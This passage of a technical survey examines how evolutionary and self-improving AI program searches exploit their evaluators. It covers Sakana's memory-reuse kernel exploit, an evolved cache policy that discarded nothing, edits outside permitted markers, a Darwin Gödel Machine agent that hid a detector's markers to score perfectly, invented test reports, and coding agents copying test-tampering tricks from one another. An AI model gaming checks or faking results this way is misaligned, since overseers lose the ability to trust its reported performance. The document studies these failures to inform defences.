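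Qiu and colleagues' other reason is that an exploit usually has few good solutions around it, so averaging over copies works against it. That may be true of some exploits, but others are easy to reach and tolerate many changes. For example, a tall simulated creature that exploits its task by falling over will still fall after small mutations to its network. Averaging would then favour falling over a walk that needs precise timing. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence yet for their explanation.

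Abdi and colleagues repeated the Countdown comparison but not the one on short answers, so their results neither support nor weaken the claim. Cognizant (2026), whose laboratory led the original work, says an expanded version of the paper adds harder reasoning tests. The abstract of *Evolution Strategies at Scale* for the 2026 ICML conference still lists "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking". The finding so far is that one model, trained with a reward that did not distinguish nonsense from correct answers, produced nonsense under GRPO with little or no penalty but not under evolution strategies.

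### The same picture from two kinds of network

Two networks can produce exactly the same output and still work very differently inside. Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley studied this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), using pictures from a website called Picbreeder. Visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of variations, and others could continue from the results.

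Each picture came from a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network, which takes the position of a point and computes its colour or brightness. Running the network for every point draws the whole picture, so changing one weight can change the picture everywhere. The researchers used gradient training to make other networks draw the same pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple that evolved networks had drawn.

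Two networks could draw the same face, with two identical eyes, but work differently inside. One could calculate each point's distance from the centre line and use a single set of weights to draw both eyes. The other could draw the left and right eyes with separate weights, some of which also affect the jaw. Changing a weight in the first network might widen both eyes together, while changing one in the second might widen one eye and bend the jaw.

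Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of organisation unified and factored, and the second fractured and entangled. A follow-up, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), summarises the findings. In the Picbreeder networks, single neurons often corresponded to recognisable features such as parts of a face, and changing one weight tended to alter the whole picture in a meaningful way. The gradient-trained networks were fragmented and disorganised, and changing a weight had incoherent effects.

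A single weight may be a poor unit for such a comparison, because a network can spread the same information over many weights in a different arrangement. Kumar and colleagues therefore also changed whole columns of weights in random directions, and the difference between the butterfly networks remained. When they looked for the main patterns across all the neurons in the gradient-trained skull network, it appeared slightly less fractured but still nothing like the evolved one. Changing the type of neuron in the apple network did not produce an organised result either.

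These checks are evidence that the difference is real, but they do not show that mutation caused it. People guided Picbreeder without a fixed target, so nobody scored the skull's ancestors by how closely they resembled a skull. Visitors choosing among variations may also have favoured networks whose mutations produce sensible changes, because a network that produces only scrambled pictures gives them nothing worth choosing. The gradient-trained networks, by contrast, had to match a finished picture point by point, which networks with either kind of organisation can do perfectly.

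The starting points differed too. Picbreeder used NEAT, so its networks began small and gained neurons over a long lineage. To isolate the effect of mutation, researchers would have to evolve networks automatically towards the finished skull, scoring them only by how well they matched it. If those networks were also fractured, the fixed target would be a more likely cause than gradient training. Researchers could also use gradient training to reproduce each picture in the skull's lineage in turn, to test whether going through the intermediate pictures matters.

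Even a clear answer would apply only to small networks that each draw one picture. A language model learns from a vast number of examples, and a patchwork that can reproduce one picture might not work for so many. The paper presents the extension of its findings to larger models as a hypothesis.

### Separating the causes

Evolutionary methods differ from each other as much as they differ from gradient training. Compared with the humanoids trained by TRPO, those from evolution strategies tolerated changes to their weights better, and those from the genetic algorithm tolerated them worse. The Picbreeder follow-up argues that its evolved networks resist forgetting, but the language models trained by evolution strategies forgot more than those trained by GRPO.

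The update rule is the most likely cause of the random drift in language models, because an update made from thirty random directions will include irrelevant changes whatever the score rewards. It also explains why evolution strategies run fast on many processors and why they needed extra experience to learn hopping and walking.

A network's tolerance of changes to its weights comes from the training objective. Evolution strategies stop producing this tolerance when the perturbations are very small, and Lehman and colleagues suggest that researchers could build a similar preference into non-evolutionary methods. Gradient training could do this by perturbing the weights during training and improving the average score of the perturbed networks.

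Such and colleagues used a maze to test the effect of changing only what evolution selects for. A simulated robot earned more reward as its straight-line distance to a goal shrank, but the direct route led into a dead end. The genetic algorithm got stuck there, and evolution strategies and two gradient-based methods also failed to reach the goal. The researchers then kept the same genetic algorithm, mutations and kind of network, with over four million weights, but selected robots for reaching places that earlier robots had not. This version found the goal. Changing what they selected for mattered more here than the choice between evolution and gradients.

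The encoding can also determine whether evolution works. Salimans and colleagues found that in some Atari games, randomly perturbed networks always took the same action whatever was on the screen, so there was little variation in behaviour to select from. Rescaling the signals inside the network made its actions more sensitive to the picture, and evolution strategies then worked on most games. The way Picbreeder's networks grow may have a comparable effect on their organisation, but the published comparison changes the encoding, the objective and the selection scheme together, so it can't isolate that effect.

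No experiment has yet separated these causes for exploits. Such an experiment would use a reward that is higher for the exploit than for the intended behaviour, give evolution and gradient training the same penalty and number of trials, and count how many runs of each ended in the exploit.

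## Program search in which a language model writes the mutations

GenProg's mutations were random edits. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, an evolutionary search over programs in which a language model writes each mutation instead. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. DeepMind introduced FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025.

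### One pass through the loop

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in detail. The user supplies an evaluator and a starting program, which can be as simple as a function that always returns the same number. Comments in the program mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change.

AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from its database, along with a few other programs as inspiration. It puts their code and scores into a prompt with the user's instructions, and sometimes adds equations or research papers. The language model replies with one or more edits, each giving the exact code to remove and the code to replace it with. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent, and the evaluator runs and scores the resulting program. AlphaEvolve then stores the new program and its score in the database, so the program can later become a parent.

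The evaluator for a mathematical problem is often short. If the aim is to find the largest graph with some property, the evaluator runs the candidate program to produce a graph, checks that the graph has the property, and returns its size. When evaluation is slower, users can order the tests from easiest to hardest and run the slow ones only on candidates that pass the earlier ones.

If AlphaEvolve always chose the best program as the parent, its database would soon fill with near copies of that program. It therefore borrows from two older methods, MAP-Elites and the island model. MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by their features and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features. A long program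 then competes only with other long ones. The island model keeps several separate populations that occasionally exchange their best programs.

FunSearch ran a smaller version of this loop. It evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, needed an evaluator that finished within 20 minutes on one processor, and used millions of replies from small language models. AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines in any programming language and needs only a few thousand replies.

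In mathematics, AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that search for an answer instead of writing one down. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far. One slow reply from the language model could therefore lead to millions of trials that each took little computation. The final construction often came from a series of programs, with the early ones making large improvements and the later ones making fine adjustments.

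### Informed guesses instead of random edits

Most random changes to a program break it, but a program edited by a language model usually still runs. The model can also change several things at once. In one example from Novikov and colleagues, a single reply adds layers to an image classifier, replaces its training method and explains why. Random mutation almost never makes several necessary changes together, but a language model that has learned from similar code may make them all in one edit, so selection doesn't have to reward each step separately.

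This makes complicated skills easier to reach, but it does the same for complicated exploits, such as the "compiler" that consisted of stored answers.

The mutations also depend on the goal. The lamp robot's genome would have mutated in the same way whatever the fitness function was, but AlphaEvolve's language model reads a description of the task and the scores of earlier programs. In Price's equation, this affects the transmission term, the average difference between parents and offspring. Suppose that 10 per cent of parents use some technique, and that the language model always preserves it and adds it to a fifth of the offspring whose parents lack it. The technique's share rises to

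0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

before selection has acted at all. The technique could equally well be an exploit.

A more capable model does not always give a better search. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with a much cheaper one. On a fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many replies but could beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that also used a cheap one. The researchers suggest that the weaker model's different ideas added useful variety.

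### What AlphaEvolve has found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The method taught in school takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49. Novikov and colleagues note that methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but AlphaEvolve's, unlike those, works recursively on larger matrices. It uses about 2 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's for each level of recursion. Over ten levels, enough for matrices with about a million rows, it would use 19 per cent fewer.

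The search also improved the best known results for 13 other matrix sizes. The evaluator rounded every number in a candidate solution to a whole or half number so that it could check the result exactly. Anyone can repeat that check without trusting the program that found the solution.

On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Some improvements were small, such as raising the largest known sum of radii for 26 circles packed into a unit square from 2.634 to 2.6358. Georgiev and colleagues later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and it again matched the best known results in most cases and improved several. They also report failures, and accept that experts could probably have made some of the improvements by traditional methods. A second AI system wrote a proof that one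 of the constructions was correct, and a third turned this into a formal proof that a computer could check.

The results in engineering are harder to verify from outside. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed uses over the previous year. The company says that the system improved a model for correcting DNA sequencing errors, which reduced mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent, and that it raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution to a power-grid problem from 14 to over 88 per cent. The company also says that the system helped design Google's next AI chips and that a logistics company used it to make its routes 10.4 per cent more efficient. A July 2026 update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve was generally available to Google's cloud customers.

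Novikov and colleagues write that automatic evaluation lets AlphaEvolve avoid incorrect suggestions from its language model, but this is true only of errors the evaluator can detect. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a mathematical problem for AlphaEvolve within a few hours, because mathematics already defines what counts as a solution. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), by contrast, describes experts who worked over many months to discover the hidden constraints that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

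### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined a language model with evolution to write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming those processors. The AI CUDA Engineer translated operations from PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, into kernels and then tried to speed them up. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch.

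Sakana had published the kernels, so other people could run them. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speed-up. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a subtle error in the code.

Sakana published a correction on 22 February, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces. It credited a reader known as @main_horse and acknowledged that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let kernels avoid the check for correct results in a number of cases.

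The exploit appears to have depended on reused memory. A kernel writes its output to a block of memory, which may still hold the results of an earlier, correct computation. If the evaluator doesn't clear that block first, a kernel that does nothing leaves the correct answer in place and passes the correctness check. It is also very fast, so an evaluator that rewards speed will score it above any real kernel, and the correctness check is the only protection.

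The people running the search could have anticipated this kind of exploit, if not the particular fault, because GenProg's candidates had already exploited faults in their evaluators. A simple test can also catch impossible speed-ups, because a kernel has to read its input from memory and write its output. If this alone takes at least 0.4 milliseconds and the original code takes 1 millisecond, no correct kernel can be more than 2.5 times as fast as the original.

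### A cache policy that kept everything

When a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in the KV cache. The cache gets very large for long prompts, so engineers use eviction policies to discard the results for tokens that seem least important. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, evolved such policies with OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. A policy's score depended on how well a language model could answer questions about a text after the policy had shrunk the model's cache.

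In one set of four runs, the best policies from two runs scored 95.6 when they were supposed to discard 88 per cent of the tokens. The model scored 95.7 with its full cache. The scores were suspiciously close, so the researchers checked which tokens the policies kept and found that they had discarded none.

The original program sorted the tokens by importance, with the most important last, and returned only the end of the list. In both runs, a mutation deleted the five characters that cut the list, so the program returned all of it. The evaluator never counted the tokens. After the researchers restored the characters, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, both below the 70.6 of the best existing method in that comparison.

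Poudel and colleagues then made the evaluator reject as invalid any policy that returned the wrong number of tokens, instead of giving it a low score that the policy could make up for elsewhere.

In another run, evolution had by iteration 1,073 produced a legitimate policy that scored 90.7 with 83 per cent of the tokens discarded, close to the researchers' own best of about 91.2. At iteration 1,264, a program that scored 95.6 replaced it as the best, and the search did not keep the legitimate policy. The new program had again lost the cut at the end of the list, but this time the cut belonged to a function outside the markers showing which code was allowed to change.

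The researchers had assumed that OpenEvolve enforced the markers, but it accepted edits anywhere in the file. Its standard prompt did not mention the markers. However, another appendix to the paper describes the prompt as a request for changes to the marked block, so it is unclear what the language model had been told. Earlier in the same run, an edit had cut a protected data structure from 22 fields to 5. Poudel and colleagues propose rejecting edits outside the markers, stating the rule in the prompt, and checking the output for policies that keep everything.

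The language model may have deleted the five characters on purpose, or it may have miscopied the line. A copying mistake is especially plausible in the long search run, which used a version of the model without step-by-step reasoning. Selection would have kept the change either way, so a careless edit and an evaluator that did no counting were enough to produce the exploit, without a clever model or any intent to cheat.

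These runs also show how closely a language model's edits can follow the starting program. In four runs totalling 2,000 iterations, no evolved policy used any of the three measurements that the researchers' best policy relies on, though all three were available. The researchers' best policy came mostly from people, since its starting version, which followed a review of the literature, already scored about 91.2 and evolution added about 0.2.

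### How one inflated score spreads

A false score does more damage in an evolutionary search than in a single test, because it also determines which program the search copies next. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a program-search system built at the Japanese company NEC. Vesper used five islands, or separate populations, of at most five programs each, and drew the parent from the top fifth by score 70 per cent of the time. If it applies this rule within each island, the top fifth is a single program. A program that reached first place by exploiting the scoring would then be the parent of about 70 per cent of new candidates on its island until another program outscored it, which may be impossible without another exploit.

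After every 50 candidates, Vesper also copies the top tenth of each island's programs to the neighbouring islands in a ring. An exploit could therefore reach all five islands after two to four exchanges, or 100 to 200 candidates. The runs with the stronger model produced between 338 and 742 candidates on average, more than an exploit would need to spread to every island.

A false score only has to rank first under this rule, so how far it exceeds the other scores makes no difference. Ranking therefore gives much less protection here than in evolution strategies, where many copies contribute to each update.

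Exploits can also spread through prompts. With the settings used in this comparison, OpenEvolve showed the language model the three highest-scoring programs and two others chosen for variety. An exploit can therefore appear as an example of good work even when the parent program does not contain one, and the model may copy it into a lineage that does not descend from the program it came from. This is closer to imitation than to inheritance. Keeping populations separate slows spread by inheritance, but it does not stop copying from prompts if the examples come from a shared list.

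### A second agent that reads each candidate

In Vesper, a coding agent writes each mutation. It can run the code, look at the errors and try again before submitting a candidate. After a candidate receives its score, a second agent reads its code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. If the second agent suspects an exploit, Vesper bars the candidate from becoming a parent.

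Ishibashi and colleagues tested this on packing 26 circles. They used two OpenAI models to write the mutations, GPT-5.2-Codex and the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The smaller model always did the checking. They ran each combination of settings twice with the same token budget. In some runs, the agents could look up the results of earlier attempts.

| Model writing the mutations | Could look up earlier attempts | Best valid score with check | Best valid score without check | Candidates flagged |
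|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 2.62721 | 2.63586 | 0% |

Ishibashi and colleagues' own table does not support their claim that the check improved results for the stronger model. The best valid score was the same with and without the check in one case, and lower with it in the other. The check did keep absurd results out of the rankings. Without it, the stronger model's runs produced scores above ten billion, and the researchers had to discard every score above 3 before comparing the runs.

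That cut-off is safe, because simple geometry rules out higher scores. The areas of the circles cannot add up to more than the square's area of 1, and for 26 circles this limits the sum of the radii to

√(26/π) ≈ 2.88

One extra line of code in the evaluator could have caught these exploits without a second agent, but it would have missed a set of slightly overlapping circles that scored 2.7. The evaluator therefore still has to test every pair of circles for overlap.

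The runs without the check also suggest that exploits don't always ruin a search. Programs with impossible scores were in the population and could become parents, yet the search still found a packing as good as any in the table. It may have found that packing before the exploits spread, or the agents may have repaired the faulty programs they inherited.

For the smaller model, the check found no exploits, and scores were slightly worse with it than without it. Ishibashi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the tokens used for checking. But the runs with the check produced only 3 to 8 per cent fewer candidates, and with two runs per setting, the difference in scores could easily be chance. They also conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The smaller model's runs without the check had no impossible scores either, which supports a difference between these two models,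 but two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

No one measured how many exploits the checking agent missed, or how many legitimate programs it rejected. Gabor and colleagues found model judges highly effective in unambiguous cases, but nothing in their benchmark was selected for getting past the judge. In Vesper, the judgement affects which candidates reproduce, as Ofria's screen did, so selection favours any exploit the checking agent fails to recognise. Vesper checks every new candidate, which is safer than testing a lineage once, but this helps less if the agent's mistakes are consistent, because it will probably accept the same trick again in the offspring.

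In the runs where the checker flagged 26 candidates on average, it would have missed about three exploits even if it had caught nine in ten. A single missed exploit would be enough to take first place on an island.

### What the edits change

A search can raise its score by inventing algorithms, adjusting numbers or exploiting its tests, and the score alone does not show which happened. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined the edits themselves. They collected 121 runs from four systems, using five language models and 16 tasks, six mathematical and ten from programming contests. Each run had 100 iterations, and together the runs produced 10,672 different programs.

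A language model labelled every edit with one or more of nine types:

- tuning numerical settings
- refining a small part of the code
- changing the program's overall structure
- combining existing methods
- making the code more efficient
- fixing a bug
- adding an outside library
- removing code
- reorganising code without changing what it does

Tuning numbers was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 3.58 times as high for edits that added an outside library, 1.61 times for efficiency edits and 1.55 times for structural changes. If 20 per cent of other edits improved the score, about 47 per cent of library edits, 29 per cent of efficiency edits and 28 per cent of structural changes would do so.

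The highest figure, for adding a library, is the least certain. It rests on 104 edits, and Pelleriti and colleagues report that this was the only type for which the labelling failed when people checked it. Overall, the model's labels matched a person's exactly on 74.5 per cent of a sample of 200 edits. The more successful types didn't necessarily produce most of the progress, because they were rare, and tuning was over-represented among the edits that led to the best programs.

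To see how much of the progress was tuning, the researchers took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and adjusted only their numbers. They used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new setting from the results of earlier ones, with 24 evaluations per program. This improved 22 of 36 programs. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared with the end of the evolutionary run, tuning matched or beat the run's final score. In one case, evolution had reached 0.521 and tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886. An ordinary numerical method could therefore have done much of what the language models did late in these runs.

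The searches also repeated themselves. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines added were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted, usually about five iterations earlier. This share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Some of this rise is expected, because deleted lines accumulate during a run.

For the contest tasks, the researchers rescored programs on private tests that the search had not used. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points, whereas OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the same private tests. The overfitted programs did not necessarily contain a deliberate trick, or even an identifiable one.

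### Whether readable code makes auditing easier

An evolved program is much easier to read than an evolved network. Poudel and colleagues traced a false score to five missing characters, while months of analysis did not fully explain Thompson's circuit. A program search also records each edit, often with the language model's explanation for it.

The lineages are also short, so an auditor can read a winning program's whole history, though each edit may change many lines. In the edit study, a typical winning program was six edits from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on contest tasks. AlphaEvolve's matrix program took 15 mutations. By comparison, the Avida lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced had 111 steps.

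However, reading only the winner comes too late to protect the search. The cache search had already replaced its honest policy by iteration 1,264. Preventing this requires examining candidates before they reproduce. A person would need 250 hours to read 1,500 candidates at ten minutes each, so Vesper gives the task to another model.

The code can also look harmless by itself. The fault in Sakana's case was in how the kernels and the evaluator used the same memory, so to find it a reader had to understand both, or run the kernels under other conditions as outsiders did. Thompson's circuit depended on its chip in a similar way. The language model's written explanation of a program may be useful to a reader, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the evaluator scores only what the program does, and so selection puts no pressure on the explanation to be accurate.

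Some evolved programs are hard to follow even when nothing is wrong with them. Georgiev and colleagues say that the programs AlphaEvolve evolves to search for constructions are not easy to interpret. They could still use the results, because a mathematician can check a finished construction without understanding the search that found it. With a kernel or a cache policy, people use the evolved program itself, and it has to work on inputs nobody has tried. Its users therefore need evidence about the code as well as about the answers it gave during the search.

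## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve changes programs that solve outside problems, while the system that makes the changes stays the same. But a coding agent is a program that can edit programs, so a search can also have agents edit themselves. Jürgen Schmidhuber described an ideal version, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for a real AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark score instead.

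### How an agent edits itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one simple agent, which consists of a language model and a folder of Python code. The code gives the model its instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

In each iteration, DGM picks a parent from its archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and writes a request for one general improvement. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from Python projects, DGM tests the child on 10 tasks, on 50 more if it can still edit code, and on another 140 if it ranks among the best. A second benchmark, Polyglot, has exercises in several programming languages.

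AlphaEvolve's archive keeps the best program of each kind, but DGM's keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores worse than its parent. DGM draws parents at random, with odds proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the agent's score as a fraction and n is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that scores 50 per cent and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, while one that scores 20 per cent gets 0.047. DGM is therefore about ten times as likely to pick the stronger agent. Once that agent has ten working children, however, its weight drops to 0.045, and a childless weaker agent has a slightly better chance.

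### What a child inherits

A child agent inherits its parent's folder of tools, instructions and working procedure. The best agent on SWE-bench inherited edits from its ancestors that let it view selected lines of a file and replace a single piece of text. Another edit made it try again if its solution was empty or changed only test files.

DGM never adjusts the model's weights, so the child inherits no changes to the model. The child doesn't inherit its parent's experience either, and the parent's failures influence it only through the request that o1 writes. The benchmark and the rules for choosing parents are outside the folder, so no agent can edit them.

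All the agents in a run use the same model, so they share its habits. Selection cannot change a habit that every agent has to the same degree. It can only favour code that corrects the habit or hides it from the evaluator.

### The gains and what produced them

Zhang and colleagues ran DGM for 80 iterations on each benchmark. They also ran versions that left out parts of the method. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the best agent solved.

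| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, latest agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Without the archive, one bad edit handicapped every later agent, and there was almost no progress. Self-editing mattered less and accounts for at most 11 of the 30 points the full method gained on SWE-bench, because scores still rose by 19 points when the unchanged starting agent made all the edits. Even this comparison favours the full method, because a full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without self-editing or without the archive cost about $10,000.

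The Polyglot scores come from only 50 tasks, so the gap between 38 and 28 per cent is five tasks. On the whole benchmark, the starting agent scored 14.2 per cent, almost the same as before, but the best agent dropped from 38.0 to 30.7. A drop like this is normal after picking the best of many candidates on a small sample, because the top score is probably partly luck. Three Polyglot runs gave similar results, averaging 40.7 per cent on the small sample.

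The diagnosing model could see the benchmark's private tests, so it could have passed answers into an agent's code. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and edits and found no sign of this. Results on other tasks support their finding. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2 to 28.9 per cent, although it had never seen that benchmark. The agent that evolved on Polyglot transferred less well, beating the starting agent by only a little over one point when run with two other models.

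### Invented test results

When the record of a task grew very long, the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one case it invented a complete report of six passing tests. The report became part of the record the model was working from, so the model continued as if the tests had passed.

Sakana AI's post *The Darwin Gödel Machine* presents the invented report as an example of the system hacking its reward function. Zhang and colleagues' paper calls it hallucination, which fits the evidence better. The behaviour came from the underlying model, which stayed fixed while the agent's code changed, and nothing suggests that selection favoured it. The benchmark runs its own tests, so an invented report earns no points.

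The researchers then tried to use DGM to remove the habit. They scored agents on three tasks, with up to 2 points for using tools properly and not inventing results. The detector looked for markers that the agent's code added to the record whenever a tool actually ran. If those markers appeared in text the model had written itself, the model was imitating a tool. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the detector's code from them.

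After 150 iterations, one agent had scored 1.67 by legitimate means, such as removing invented results from the text. Another had scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage. Its last edit replaced the marked records with records in a different format, so the detector had no markers to find, whether or not the model was still inventing results.

This is a fitness exploit, but it doesn't show that the model meant to cheat. The edit looks like tidier record-keeping, and a comment in the code describes it that way. A model that had lost track of the instruction could have made the same change. Zhang and colleagues report that such exploits were more frequent when they left the detector visible, which suggests that access to the scoring code helps a model find them.

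### Finding the exploit in the lineage

DGM stores each agent's parent and the exact lines that changed between them. Sakana AI says this record let the researchers catch the exploit quickly. Only two edits separated the starting agent from the one with the perfect score, so the researchers had very little code to read, and those edits included the lines that removed the markers.

Ofria used lineages in Avida while the experiment was running, but the DGM researchers used them afterwards, to explain a score that DGM had already accepted. A record of ancestors does not prevent an exploit, and somebody has to decide which agents to examine. An agent with a perfect score on a difficult problem is an obvious choice, but an exploit that raised the score from 1.2 to 1.5 might have gone unnoticed.

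Zhang and colleagues ran all the agents in sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a program can reach), set time limits and monitored the edits. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour. They are confident that their experiments were never unsafe, but write that scaled-up versions could be. They suggest, among other things, adding a part that agents cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. Sakana AI concludes that this exploit was easy to detect but that preventing such attempts needs more work.

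### Successors

Later systems differ from DGM in how they choose parents and in what their agents can edit or share. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants. This addresses DGM's assumption that an agent good at fixing bugs will also be good at producing better agents. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task instead of between generations.

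In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents can edit the procedure that creates new agents. An agent can therefore change how it makes future changes, as well as how it does its tasks. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share experience, so an improvement can spread beyond one lineage.

### Safety code under selection

Editable code may include safety measures, such as a filter that blocks dangerous commands. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that selection will remove a filter if it slows the agent down or rejects high-scoring outputs, because versions without it score better. This can happen without the agent deciding to evade the filter. The paper also notes that safety code in DGM has no more protection than any other code in the folder.

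This is an argument rather than a measurement, and DGM's selection rule suggests that the process could be slow. If a filter lowers an agent's score from 50 to 49 per cent, removing it raises the odds of becoming a parent by only about 5 per cent. Chance alone moves a score on 200 tasks by about 3.5 points, so selection would only weakly favour removing the filter. But selection would not preserve the filter either. If an edit deleted it by accident, the benchmark would show no loss, and every descendant would lack it.

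### Inheritance through memory

Many agents keep notes or reusable skills from earlier tasks. These can change an agent's behaviour even if its code and model stay the same.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. It reports that agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and that they introduced security weaknesses when they created and reused tools. Misevolution affected even agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of the time.

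The later report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) explains how the memory problem can arise. An agent stores the episodes that received good feedback and retrieves them as a guide when a new task looks similar. Suppose an agent once skipped a permission check, finished quickly and got a good rating. The stored episode includes the shortcut, so the agent may repeat it on a task where the check matters. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) studies the same process in agents that save successful methods as skills. It reports that its countermeasure stopped unsafe skills from spreading while keeping performance close to that of agents without the countermeasure.

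Feedback selects which episodes the agent keeps, so this resembles evolution inside a single agent. It is also harder to review than a code edit, because a stored episode can accurately describe something that worked and become harmful only when the agent applies it elsewhere.

### Inheritance through messages and shared work

An agent can also pick up an exploit from another agent that is not its ancestor. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), researchers at Meta and Duke University, measured this directly in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They first trained open models to exploit their tests, using synthetic documents that described weaknesses in a testing tool and then reinforcement learning with an evaluator that had those weaknesses. They did not use an evolutionary algorithm.

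Two of these models served as sources. One usually added a file that changed how the testing tool reported failures, and the other usually ended the tests early. The researchers paired each source with 14 ordinary models, which they did not train, on 163 hard programming problems. They counted an exploit only if the code contained a known trick, passed the weak evaluator and failed a stricter one. They checked 400 of these cases by hand, and all were exploits.

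They tested several routes. In one, the target model saw up to ten of the source's solutions to other problems, labelled as passing. In another, both agents wrote their solutions and results to a shared memory over 12 rounds. In a third, the source wrote a plan in ordinary language and the target wrote the code. The table gives the percentage of exploits for some of the targets when the source was the one that changed the test reports.

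| Target model | Ten code examples | Shared memory | Plan, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 28.7 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40.9 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 11.1 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 |

The source model had 14 billion weights and was much smaller than most of the target models. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the trick from code far more often than it followed a plan containing it, while Llama 3.3 never copied it from code but carried it out when given a plan that included it. Testing only code or only plans can therefore make a model look safe when the other would affect it.

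Low exploit rates on a first attempt can also mislead. GPT-5.5 almost never copied the exploit on its first attempt, but when that attempt failed and it received the error messages, it went on to use an exploit in about 25 per cent of cases. The targets are unlikely to have found these tricks by themselves. In the controls, sources with only one of the two kinds of training produced rates of at most 2.1 per cent, and plans from an ordinary model produced rates of at most 1 per cent.

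### When an exploit keeps spreading

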